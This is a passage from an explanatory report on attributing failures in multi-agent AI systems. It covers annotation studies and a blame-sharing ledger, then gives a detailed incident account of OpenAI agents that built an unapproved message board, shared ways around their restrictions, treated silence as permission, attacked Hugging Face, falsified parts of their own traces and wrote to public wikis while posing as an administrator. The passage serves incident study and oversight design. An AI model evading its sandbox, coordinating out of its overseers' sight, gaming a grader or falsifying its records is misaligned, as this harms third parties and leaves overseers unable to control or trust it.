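Full traces raised step accuracy by 13 percentage points, and most of that gain depended on the inputs. Step accuracy rose by another three points when Chen and colleagues also let the method rerun the system with a suspected mistake corrected and check the next three steps. Without the correct result of the task, step accuracy was 26 per cent from the trace and about 28 per cent with reruns. Current models would probably score higher than GPT-4o, but the inputs would still matter, because no model can tell from the word "confirmed" what the verifier had read.

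Early mistakes were hard to find even with full traces. In Magentic-One's runs, step accuracy was 8 per cent when the decisive error came in the first third of the run, 19 per cent in the middle third and 52 per cent in the last. A poor plan may cause no visible trouble until much later, when another agent gets stuck. The orchestrator makes most of these plans, so the mistakes of the agent with the widest influence over the network may also be the hardest to trace.

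Many operators won't have full traces. Because A2A treats the other agent as opaque, a restaurant whose agent delegates work to a supplier's agent can see little more of that work than an output-only log would show. Recording everything can also expose private instructions and personal data contained in the inputs. Chen and colleagues used public tasks, removed personal identifiers and checked each trace by hand before releasing it.

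### When annotators name different causes

A single label per run hides how far experts disagree. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experienced developers to examine 289 runs. Each developer independently decided whether each step contributed to the failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done. They received no guidance on what a correct approach would look like.

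Of the steps that anyone marked, 56.1 per cent were marked by only one annotator, 27.8 per cent by two and 16.2 per cent by all three, so when one annotator marked a step, each of the others had also marked it about 48 per cent of the time. One reason for the disagreement is that a task can have several valid solutions. An annotator who expects the agents to search the web first will find fault with a step that another accepts as the start of a solution in code.

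A study by In and colleagues ranked the steps by the number of annotators who marked them, and compared this ranking with one built from three answers by the same language model. The comparison is scored from 0 to 1, with most weight given to the steps with the widest agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on generated teams, where random rankings scored 0.31, and 0.44 on the longer Magentic-One runs, where random rankings scored 0.13. Combining answers from different companies' models gave higher scores, up to 0.82 on generated teams and 0.50 on Magentic-One runs.

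Their conclusion that models seemed bad at attribution mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer is too strong. A ranking earns partial credit, so its score can't be compared directly with an accuracy figure, and a score of 0.44 on long runs leaves much room for improvement. The annotators could also mark as many steps as they liked, so some of their disagreement may come from how strict each was. The TraceElephant annotators, who had to name one step under an agreed rule, reached a first-round agreement of 0.64 for steps and 0.72 for agents, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

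A shared rule probably reduces disagreement, but only by settling in advance whether an invented fact counts against the researcher or the verifier. This hardly matters to a developer, because it makes sense to repair both. But an overseer who must name one agent needs to know that other experts might have named another, and can't learn this from a tool that returns a single name.

### Which topologies are harder to diagnose

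An investigator who knows which agents could have sent information to which others can rule out some explanations of a failure. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this knowledge helps a model recognise the type of failure, such as ignored input or a missing check. They did not ask the model to name the agent or step responsible.

One of their traces resembles the pesto case. Agents with a shared message pool were building a tool for transferring files, and a reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers. The tester instead added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepted them. Each message fits the one before it, so a reader can spot the fault only by knowing that the tester could read the reviewer's request in the pool.

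Liu and colleagues measured how often a program could identify a network's topology from a trace, which it must do before diagnosing a failure if nobody has supplied a diagram. They don't give diagnosis scores for each topology. They used 408 traces from a single code base, changing only how the agents were connected. The program recognised 89.2 per cent of centralised networks, 87.3 per cent of layered ones, 72.5 per cent of decentralised ones and 56.9 per cent of those with a shared message pool. A pool is probably hardest because its entries have no named recipients, and a trace may not record who read them. This difficulty depends more on how many agents each message can reach than on how many are in the network. In a ring of 1,200 agents, an agent's error must have come from itself or one of its two neighbours, while in a shared pool it could have come from any of the other 1,199.

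Knowing the topology helped a weak, cheap model much more than a strong one. Liu and colleagues tested this on 851 traces, using a score from 0 to 1 that weights 14 failure types equally. It raised gpt-mini's score from 0.173 to 0.350, but gpt-5.4's only from 0.372 to 0.399. With the topology that the program inferred, gpt-mini still scored 0.346.

These gains can't be credited to the topology alone. The models received the topology's name along with a description of its typical problems and the frequency of each failure type in earlier traces with that topology. Each topology in the 851 traces also came from only one system. All the shared-pool traces, for instance, were from MetaGPT, so the frequencies may have reflected failures specific to MetaGPT rather than failures common to shared pools. In another set, with artificial faults and a wider mix of systems, gpt-mini's score rose only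 from 0.304 to 0.321 and gpt-5.4's from 0.320 to 0.356.

### An audit ledger that divides the blame

These methods look for one agent after a run has ended. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) proposes a system that divides blame among agents while the network is running. It is designed for settings such as traffic control and power grids, where learning agents choose actions to earn a numerical reward.

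The system records every action, message and outside shock as an entry in a ledger. Each entry contains a digest, a short code calculated from the data, which no longer matches if someone later alters the data. The software then links entries by possible influence, using Granger tests, which check whether one agent's past behaviour improves predictions of another's later behaviour. A common cause can produce a false link, for example when two agents react to the same signal but one is slightly slower.

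To divide the blame for an event e among N agents, Alqithami adapts the Shapley value from game theory, a way of sharing a joint result according to what each participant adds. Let φ(e, S) be 1 if the event would still happen when only the agents in group S could influence what led to it, and 0 otherwise. The blame of agent i is the sum, over every group S without i, of

[|S|! × (N − |S| − 1)! ÷ N!] × [φ(e, S plus i) − φ(e, S)]

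where |S| is the number of agents in the group. The second bracket shows whether adding agent i makes the event happen, and the first makes the sum an average over every order in which the agents could join.

With the orchestrator's behaviour taken as fixed, the formula divides the blame in the pesto case between the researcher and the verifier. If the orchestrator sends nothing to the owner without the verifier's approval, it takes both agents to produce the wrong answer. Each completes the pair in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half the blame. If the orchestrator would have sent the unchecked claim anyway, the researcher alone is enough to produce the wrong answer and gets all the blame. The earliest-correction rule would select the researcher in both situations. The formula's result depends on what would have happened without the verifier, which a trace of the actual run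 may not show.

The exact calculation soon becomes impossible as the number of agents grows. With 100 agents, there are 2⁹⁹ groups to consider for each agent, or about 6 × 10²⁹. The software therefore samples a small number of groups per event, 32 in Alqithami's storage example. It can then change the rewards of the agents with the most blame, modify their behaviour or slow their connections.

In Alqithami's simulations of up to 100 agents, the system prevented collusion and resource hoarding in at least 90 per cent of 360 configurations. The average collective reward was 12 to 18 per cent higher than with agents trained by PPO, a standard learning method, and a common measure of inequality was up to 33 per cent lower. Alqithami also proves that if an adversary loses more to interventions, on average, than it gains, the long-run share of harmful interactions stays below some constant less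 than one. This guarantee is weak because the constant could be 0.99.

A simulation, unlike a deployed network, lets the experimenter remove an agent, run the same situation again and compare the calculated blame with the agent's actual effect. It can also show how storage and computing needs grow with the number of agents. But the reported gains in reward and equality don't establish that the blame was correct, since slowing a well-connected agent might break up collusion no matter who started it. They are also weak evidence about agents that persuade one another in ordinary language, because those agents' messages are much harder to turn into the series of numbers that a Granger test needs.

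### Causes, duties and failures without a decisive step

The rules give different answers to the pesto case partly because they mix causal attribution with responsibility. Causal attribution identifies which change would have led to a different outcome. Responsibility depends on what each agent was supposed to do and whether it had the information and tools to do it. The researcher's invention and the verifier's approval were both causes, but whether the verifier bears more of the responsibility depends on its instructions and on what the orchestrator gave it. Neither causation nor responsibility determines which person or company is accountable. In the refund case at the Tokyo conference, the model made the mistake and the team answered for it, but that doesn't establish who was legally at fault.

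Sometimes no agent is at fault for a failure. *Verifying the Verifiers* distinguishes agents' failures on software tasks from defects in the tasks. Human annotators agreed closely on this distinction (0.929, where 1 is perfect), and the best automated judge, which could run the code, came near that level (0.833). Weaker judges tended to attribute the agent's failure to a plausible but nonexistent defect in the task. An automated investigator can therefore be biased in favour of the agent it examines.

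Other failures have no decisive error under the usual definition, because no single correction would have prevented them. Suppose three copies of the researcher each invent "no nuts", and the orchestrator takes a majority vote. Correcting any one copy still leaves two wrong votes against one right one. Alqithami's formula would give each copy a third of the blame. This case matters because copies of one model often share mistakes. However, the method behind *Who&When Pro* excludes it when the copies fail together, because it keeps only failures that one injected error caused.

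A run can also go wrong gradually. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) studied 47 failed runs of coding agents by continuing each one many times from different points and estimating the chance of success at each. The chance fell mainly at one step in some runs and over several steps in others. One gradual failure lasted 64 steps and had only a 12 per cent chance of success at the start. The method placed its decisive step at 11 and its point of no return at 25, and the first explicit sign of trouble came at 29. An investigator could justify tracing the failure to any of these steps, or could blame whoever gave the agent a task that it would probably fail. The point of no return is also an estimate. *Failure as a Process* (2026) uses "unrecoverable" to mean only that nobody saw the agent recover from the error.

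All these benchmarks assume a complete and true trace, which investigators of a real incident may not have. TraceElephant's recording program copies everything that passes between an agent and its model, but the copy doesn't show whether a tool's reply was accurate. A tamper-evident ledger has a similar limit, because it preserves false entries along with true ones. If agents agreed on a plan through an unlogged file, the decisive step may be missing from the trace. In that case, a method that must always name a step will name the wrong one.

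## An incident investigation: the message board OpenAI's agents built in 2026

The benchmarks for failure attribution use short runs with a handful of agents. A real case in July 2026 involved about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents. OpenAI meant to keep them apart while it tested their hacking skills, but they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a shared software repository. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

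On August 26, 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is a shorter account with some further details. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used data that OpenAI supplied to study how the agents communicated and why they joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. Almost all the published evidence about what OpenAI's staff saw and decided comes from OpenAI.

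### From one note to a message board

Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Agents could install software from Artifactory, a repository of software packages that OpenAI ran on its own network. Many sandboxes logged in to it with the same credential. Artifactory doesn't separate its users' activity, so an agent browsing it could see what other agents had fetched or written.

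On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in the repository asking for it. The next day, other agents found such notes while exploring the repository and began to write their own. According to OpenAI, they used the credential they already had and didn't exploit any flaw. The notes grew into a message board, which by late June agents were also using to share ways around OpenAI's restrictions.

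OpenAI traces the habit to legitimate training in which its models learn to delegate work to a small number of subagents through a collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool learned to communicate through other channels, and further training reinforced the behaviour.

In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the repository after an outage, which erased the board as a side effect. Agents re-created it on July 8, a day after OpenAI restarted its security tests. Wijk and colleagues trace the main board to an agent that had discovered it could write entries in the repository. About seven hours after that discovery, the agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help. It did not know that other agents had opened a smaller board a few hours earlier.

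A model keeps what it learned in training even after a shared store is erased. The model behind most of the July activity had trained during the weeks when agents were using the earlier board. OpenAI reviewed one of that model's training runs and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly constant, but serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. The model may therefore have learned the habit in training and kept it after the board was wiped. The review can't show that the July agents would have failed to find the channel without that training.

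### Which agents found the board and what they posted

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Before the incident, 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with impossible tasks searched their surroundings for another way to pass, and found signs of other agents. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to end up on the board.

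Most of the roughly 1,200 participants were therefore stuck agents, not a random sample of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack also ran on the same internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, with some of its usual safeguards switched off.

Three hours after the main board's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. Many more joined on July 10 and 11, when OpenAI launched new batches of agents. Membership therefore grew both because the board spread and because new agents arrived, so its growth should not be used to calculate how fast the board spread.

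| Kind of message | Number, July 7–13 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 | 53% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% |
| Coordination, such as assignments and requests to wait | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automated logs | 3,115 | 4% |

Wijk and colleagues sorted these messages by simple text patterns, so the categories are approximate. The agents also shared at least 5,161 files, which they had to split into 972,978 entries. Anyone monitoring only the number of entries would mostly have been counting file fragments.

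The board's effect on the attack depended on the number of agents and how many of them could read each message. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one in 500 chance of finding a working password. The chance that at least one finds it is 91 per cent (1 − 0.998¹²⁰⁰), whether or not the agents can communicate. If they can't, an average of 2.4 agents will have the password, whereas all 1,200 can use it if a finder posts it on a common board.

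Something similar happened on July 10, when one agent found Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed on the internet, and posted them. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to extract data from one of the company's servers. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of others took it up. (The reports disagree about the credentials: Wijk and colleagues mention two, OpenAI 14. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before they published theirs.)

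### Coordinators, mailboxes and signatures

About ten hours after the main board began, an agent with the same task as the board's founder introduced itself. It had a much larger budget, so the founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its work. The successor then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active, and that its share fell from about 20 per cent on July 9 to about 5 per cent by July 11.

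Counting only this coordinator's direct orders probably understates its influence, because agents passed parts of their assignments on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 per cent.

Removing this coordinator would probably not have prevented the attack. It sent some assignments related to Hugging Face, but other agents took the leading roles. An AI classifier labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It assigned 97 of them an interest in how the test was scored, but only 25 a direct assignment or an agreed division of labour. Agents could have several motives, and the investigators did not check the labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined after reading the board,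 without being ordered to. Removing the hub of a star network disconnects the other agents, but any reader of the board could take over as coordinator.

Some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group. The coordinator assigned recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. A developer who tested one agent alone would not see this behaviour, because there would be no group to help. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some results that even a very long-running single agent of similar ability could not have reached, though they would need more experiments to be sure.

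The common listing soon grew too long to read comfortably. On the evening of July 9, when it had reached 14 megabytes, an agent created a personal mailbox, a folder where others could leave messages for it, but no agent used it. About five hours later, another agent independently created a mailbox that received replies. Other agents copied the idea, and the investigators counted 19,504 mailbox messages by the end of July 13.

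Mailboxes changed how messages were routed and reduced what each agent had to read. They looked private, but any agent that opened the folder could read the contents, and an overseer with a copy of the repository could have too. One agent looked into another's mailbox and copied the idea from it.

Agents also developed rules for shared work, including requests to wait and vetoes, but these worked unevenly. In one team, an agent announced a countdown before replacing a colleague's missing file. It received no objection and went ahead, and the colleague thanked it on returning. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, then treated their silence as consent. OpenAI also describes an agent that noted in its reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. After another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, it continued as though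 it now had permission, although no person had given either agent that authority.

Nothing prevented an agent from posting under another agent's name, and on July 13 one agent reported that it had done so by accident and set off an unwanted action. About half an hour later, agents began to use digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages. A valid signature showed that a message came from the holder of a particular key, but not which agent that was, because nobody had verified the original claim to a name. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

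### A mistake about the scoring

The attack grew out of the agents' false belief that the grader would also check how they got their answers. They had drawn this conclusion from a published description of ExploitGym, but OpenAI's version had no such check. Within hours of the board's start, agents had a way to obtain the answers without solving the tasks, and Wijk and colleagues believe they could have received full marks by submitting those answers. Instead, hundreds of agents worked for days on ways to deceive the supposed check. They turned to Hugging Face largely in the hope of finding details of the grader there.

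The agents did correct some other errors. Their virtual computers restarted from time to time, and agents posted theories about the cause. One suggested that the computers were running out of memory, and the others dropped the idea after several agents reported restarts without any memory shortage. When another agent wrongly predicted the time of the next restart, others quickly pointed out the mistake.

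Agents could compare such predictions with what happened to them, but they had little chance to test the belief about the grader because they stopped running soon after submitting an answer. This fits the experiments by Li, Wang and colleagues, in which readers almost always repeated a false claim when the shared store held no competing true one. It also shows why a store with many contributors can stay wrong. The agents had read the same description and had no independent source on OpenAI's grader, so additional agents could repeat the claim but not add evidence for it.

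### How most of the board joined the attack

Before the discovery early on July 11, about 20 per cent of the agents on the board were involved in activity against Hugging Face. The share rose rapidly from about 06:00 UTC, and the rate at which agents joined peaked between 08:00 and 09:00. By the afternoon, about 60 per cent of the board's messages and files concerned the attack. Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90 per cent of them joined it, although some may have taken part only briefly.

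The nine-in-ten figure comes from agents that had mostly reached the board because they were looking for a way to cheat, and nearly all of them were copies of one model with the same aim. It doesn't show that other agents would join an attack they read about at the same rate. Some of these agents might have turned to Hugging Face without the board. In May, an agent looking for a missing file had searched the company's site on its own. The speed of the change on July 11 is the best evidence that the posts themselves influenced the agents.

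A direct test would be to run the same agents on the same tasks with and without the board, as Kim, Gu and colleagues did for small teams. The investigators could not do this because OpenAI had cut off access to the main model after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but few acted on this. A small number refused to take part. One agent asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner, and another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). A search of all the traces found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did so. Some raised their concerns on the board instead. OpenAI therefore could not have relied on the agents to report one another.

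At about 01:30 on July 12, many of the agents stopped running at once, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. By early that morning, all 11 agents that an AI analyst had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were no longer running. The fall in activity is weak evidence that the attack depended on them, because many ordinary agents stopped at the same time and the search for the grader had produced little. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

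### What OpenAI's staff saw

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used the board and reached the internet | An internal team saw an agent do both |
| June 27 | Scanned the internal network | Responders linked an alert to ExploitGym and the board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–6 | Overloaded the repository and caused an outage | Responders found an administrator-level break-in, rebuilt the repository and removed the shared credential from new runs |
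| July 7–8 | Re-created the board | Restarted the security tests |
| July 10–13 | Attacked Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| July 19 | Gained further access to OpenAI's systems | Investigated an alert about unusual account activity and began to stop the tests |
| July 20 | | Linked the activity to Hugging Face |

By June 27, two weeks before the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face, responders had connected the test to an improvised message board. But OpenAI writes that neither the board's existence nor the significance of the communication was apparent in early July to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. A board may be the easiest place to watch a network, but watching it helps only if the people who understand what is on it can reach those who decide whether to continue.

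In July, staff responded to the break-in by blocking the route the agents had used, revoking credentials and restricting requests to the repository. They did not treat communication between the agents as a danger in itself, and the agents had a new board within two days of the restart.

OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It doesn't explain why on-call staff thought the June run could continue, and it says it is still reviewing its response process. The staff may have lacked important information, or had it and misjudged the risk. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and each calls for a different remedy.

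OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. An ordinary security tool raised the July 19 alert, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. That day, agents running on a different internal model had found material that earlier agents had left in the repository and used it to regain administrator access.

Hugging Face had announced a break-in on July 16, without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its response to the break-in. It had also seen the address of OpenAI's repository in its investigation. The companies could establish that the agents were OpenAI's without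 knowing which agent had done what. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the connection on July 21 and promised a technical report.

### How a shared credential weakened attribution

In May and June, many agents used the same credential for the repository, so a record of that login would not have shown which agent had used it. OpenAI removed the credential from new runs in early July, but the new board required no login, so the change did not make it easier to tell which agent was writing.

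The names that agents gave themselves did not reliably identify them, since any agent could post under any name. Wijk and colleagues were at first unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent. They also thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was part of the names of the board's founder and its successor.

To identify writers reliably, the investigators had to search the agents' traces, which they call transcripts, for the action that posted each message. In a random sample of 100 messages, AI analysts found the exact action for 93 and the likely agent for another six. This method works only with a nearly complete set of traces. When the investigators had about 285 traces, OpenAI could find the writer of only about a quarter of a sample of messages about the attack. Hugging Face had none of these traces, so it could not have identified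 any writers this way.

Knowing which agent wrote a message also doesn't establish which agent caused the attack. The founding agent asked for Hugging Face credentials, a different agent found them, and others reproduced the break-in, organised the work and extended it. If any one of them had stopped, another copy of the same model might have taken its place. Applying the earliest-correction rule requires knowing whether changing one action would have prevented the failure, and here nobody can know that without rerunning the network.

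The traces were not fully reliable either, because some agents had falsified parts of their own records.

### What six days on site could establish

OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models, worth about $400,000, but did not pay them. The conclusions they could draw depended heavily on the data they received.

| Visit | Traces available | Board entries available | Position at the end of the visit |
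|---|---|---|---|
| July 30–31 | About 80, later about 280 | About 150,000, later 1.2 million | No confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | 1.2 million | Better grasp of the agents' reasoning, but most of the attack missing from the traces |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Traces covered a little over 90 per cent of activity on the board |

After the first visit, Wijk and colleagues proposed a broader set of data. OpenAI decided to proceed with the data they already had, because assembling the rest would take substantially longer. OpenAI provided the larger set after the investigators' second draft pointed out the gap and OpenAI's own analysis confirmed it. If the investigation had ended in early August, it would have been based on a minority of the relevant traces.

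The investigation had some gaps. Agents also communicated through other parts of the repository and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised messages that passed through the repository. The investigators found this plausible but did not check it carefully. They also saw only one trace from before the early July wipe.

Three people could not have read all this material. At ten seconds each, reading the 70,288 messages in the table of message types would take 195 hours, nearly all the working time of three people over six 12-hour days. The traces were far longer, often many millions of tokens each. Even at one million tokens per trace, 1,300 traces contain roughly a billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 8,300 eight-hour days to finish them. A shared board keeps the messages in one place, but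 the reasons for acting on them are spread across the traces of all the agents that read it.

The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only part of them. One analyst overlooked a large amount of data for a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of traces. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. Wijk and colleagues found no case of an analyst lying to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed.

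Some findings depend much more than others on these analysts. Anyone with a copy of the board can recount its entries, and OpenAI confirmed a sample of the reconstructed times. But an AI classifier produced the figure of about 700 attackers and the motives attributed to the agents that joined. A sympathetic analyst might understate deception but exaggerate how well the agents coordinated, so its errors could run in either direction. The investigators think that a careful person with enough time would have made fewer mistakes, but that nobody could have done the work by hand in six days.

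### The limits on the investigation and its critics

OpenAI set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the question about the test. The agreement did not cover the board's origins in May, the agents' later access to OpenAI's own systems, the safeguards, or OpenAI's response and remedies.

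Before this incident, the investigators had published a broader plan for investigating such cases. Under that plan, they would also examine whether an incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances and how training had produced the behaviour. For these three questions, readers have only OpenAI's account or no answer. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, and allowed them to quote no more than 30 passages of the agents' original reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so.

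Outsiders had called for wider disclosure before these terms existed. One question in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) was how the AI had rationalised its behaviour. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and for details of the attack that others in the industry could study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The investigation answers the question about reasoning at length. It does less to meet Delangue's request, because the reports contain excerpts and not the full traces or the board. Unlike a public wiki that agents edit, the board was readable only within OpenAI while it was active, so other researchers have no copies of their own to check the findings against.

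METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues disclose that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again. They write that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They respond that they stand by their substantive conclusions, that OpenAI was forthcoming with staff and data, and that early access for independent researchers sets a valuable precedent. This response is reasonable for the questions they were able to study, since OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted traces and they describe the gaps in detail. It can't make up for the questions that the agreement excluded, including the decision to let the June run continue.

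### OpenAI's position and remedies

OpenAI argues that communication between agents is not a problem in itself. Its models can divide a task among a few subagents through an official tool. The experiments on small teams also suggest that messages can correct errors as well as spread them. The July board, by contrast, was an unapproved channel between agents with separate tasks, with a reach of up to about 1,200 agents. OpenAI blames the incident on a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals.

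OpenAI also argues that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity. In preliminary tests, a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI examined. The models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software of those products.

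OpenAI ran these retrospective tests itself, and the investigators did not assess them. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough in a large network. If 5 per cent of agents would otherwise attempt a break-in, a hundredfold reduction leaves 0.05 per cent, or ten agents in a test with 20,000. If one of the ten succeeds and posts its method on a board, the rarity of such agents no longer matters much. OpenAI doesn't say whether the agents in its test could read messages from others that had already broken in.

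According to OpenAI, the monitoring it now uses would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI had used its knowledge of this incident to improve the monitors in its review, so they may do less well on behaviour that nobody has seen before. It also doesn't report how many false alarms they would raise. A page only helps if someone acts on it, and the June alert had already given staff two weeks to act.

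The remedies OpenAI had announced by August 26 address both detection and the decision to stop a run. It removed Artifactory from the research sandboxes, tightened their isolation and began to require monitoring of reasoning in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It is training models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and to stop safely when a task is impossible. OpenAI is also adding to its incident response plan a procedure for cases where models act against their developers' intentions. The procedure will list unauthorised coordination between agents as a reason to escalate, and specify who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. The published remedies do not mention giving each agent its own identity, so if agents found a new shared channel, it could again be hard to tell which agent did what.

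For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, responders traced the alert to real activity by the agents. If OpenAI had classed that alert as one of the most severe, the new rule would have required responders to pause the run.

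## Observation from outside: a public wiki and a social network used by agents

Wijk and colleagues could study the July message board only because OpenAI gave them the agents' traces. Some of OpenAI's agents had also left messages on public websites that spring. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher, found these messages with their colleagues in late August 2026 while searching the web for unauthorised activity by agents. They published their analysis and data at collusion.wiki in September.

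Researchers counted about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 self-chosen names over six weeks. Most were on DSEwiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. The site is 25 years old, and people had edited it only 20 times in the past decade.

### What the agents gained from each other's answers

The agents had a timed research task, usually with five questions. In one example, an agent had 15 minutes and 44 seconds to answer the first question. It then had a break of 43 minutes and 30 seconds, during which it could search the web but didn't know the next question. When that question came, it had 65 seconds to answer. The first question might be how many Americans used tobacco in 1990, and the second might be the same question for a different year, country or product. An agent working alone had to guess what would change and gather data in advance.

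Many agents received questions that others had already answered. An agent that had reached the second question could post it on the wiki, and another agent still in its break could research it for nearly 45 minutes instead of 65 seconds. If the post included the answer, the second agent hardly needed to research at all.

This advantage depended on how many agents had the same questions. If 1,000 agents all have the same five questions, the first to reach each one can help the other 999. If every agent has different questions, the agents can share sources and methods but have no answers to copy, however many of them read the wiki.

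The agents were allowed to read the web but not write to it, and they found a way to write anyway. They also discussed how to get around other restrictions. Fourteen minutes after one agent posted a method, another wrote that it had used the method successfully. This shows how quickly a post could influence a reader, but the second agent's report is the only evidence outsiders have that the method worked.

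### What the edit history shows

Simon Willison, a software developer, gives dates for most of the main events on his weblog.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 11 | Agents make test edits on another wiki |
| May 24 | Agents begin posting lists of links on DSEwiki |
| June 2 | A moderator notices the posts and removes them |
| June 16 | Activity jumps, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| June 19 | Agents notice that the moderator is deleting pages and make backup copies |
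| June 21 | First visits from network addresses linked to OpenAI's staff |
| June 22 | The agents stop |
| July 1–2 | A last burst of edits on a different topic |

Agents made roughly 17,000 edits on DSEwiki, about three quarters of them in the busiest week. During that week they made more than one edit a minute, and the moderator couldn't delete pages fast enough to keep up.

The jump on June 16 looks like a cascade, but the edit history can't show whether the habit spread among agents that were already running or OpenAI launched a new batch. Both happened on the July board. Outsiders also don't know how the agents found this wiki, as Willison points out. Many copies of one model might have made the same search and found it independently.

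The number of names is also an unreliable count of agents, because one agent could use several names and several agents could choose the same one. Many names contained a date, apparently because OpenAI had told each agent that it was running on a different, randomly chosen day. Some of the text is also missing, because DSEwiki keeps a permanent copy only of edits longer than 64 characters. If a moderator deleted a page of shorter posts, nobody can recover it.

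The server's public logs give some idea of how much agents read. In June, DSEwiki received 380,901 page requests from addresses that OpenAI lists for ChatGPT-User, the tool its models use to open web pages. That is about 22 requests for every edit the agents made over the whole period. A request shows that the tool fetched a page, but not whether an agent used what was on it.

### How the researchers linked the agents to OpenAI

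About half the names, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26", referred to OpenAI. The names alone are weak evidence, because anyone can edit the wiki under any name. The agents themselves posed as one of the site's administrators, using an account with an almost identical name.

The network addresses are harder to fake, but they identify the computers, not the people responsible for them. Of the roughly 17,000 edits, 98.5 per cent came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses heavily. Many other companies also rent computers there, so this evidence is consistent with OpenAI being responsible but does not rule out others.

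The page requests point more specifically to OpenAI. Within minutes of an edit from Azure, the same page usually received a request from one of ChatGPT-User's addresses. An impostor could choose a name that mentioned OpenAI and rent a computer from Azure, but would also have had to use OpenAI's own tool to produce these requests. This is strong evidence that the agents ran on OpenAI's models. It doesn't show that OpenAI was running the agents, because its customers can use those models too.

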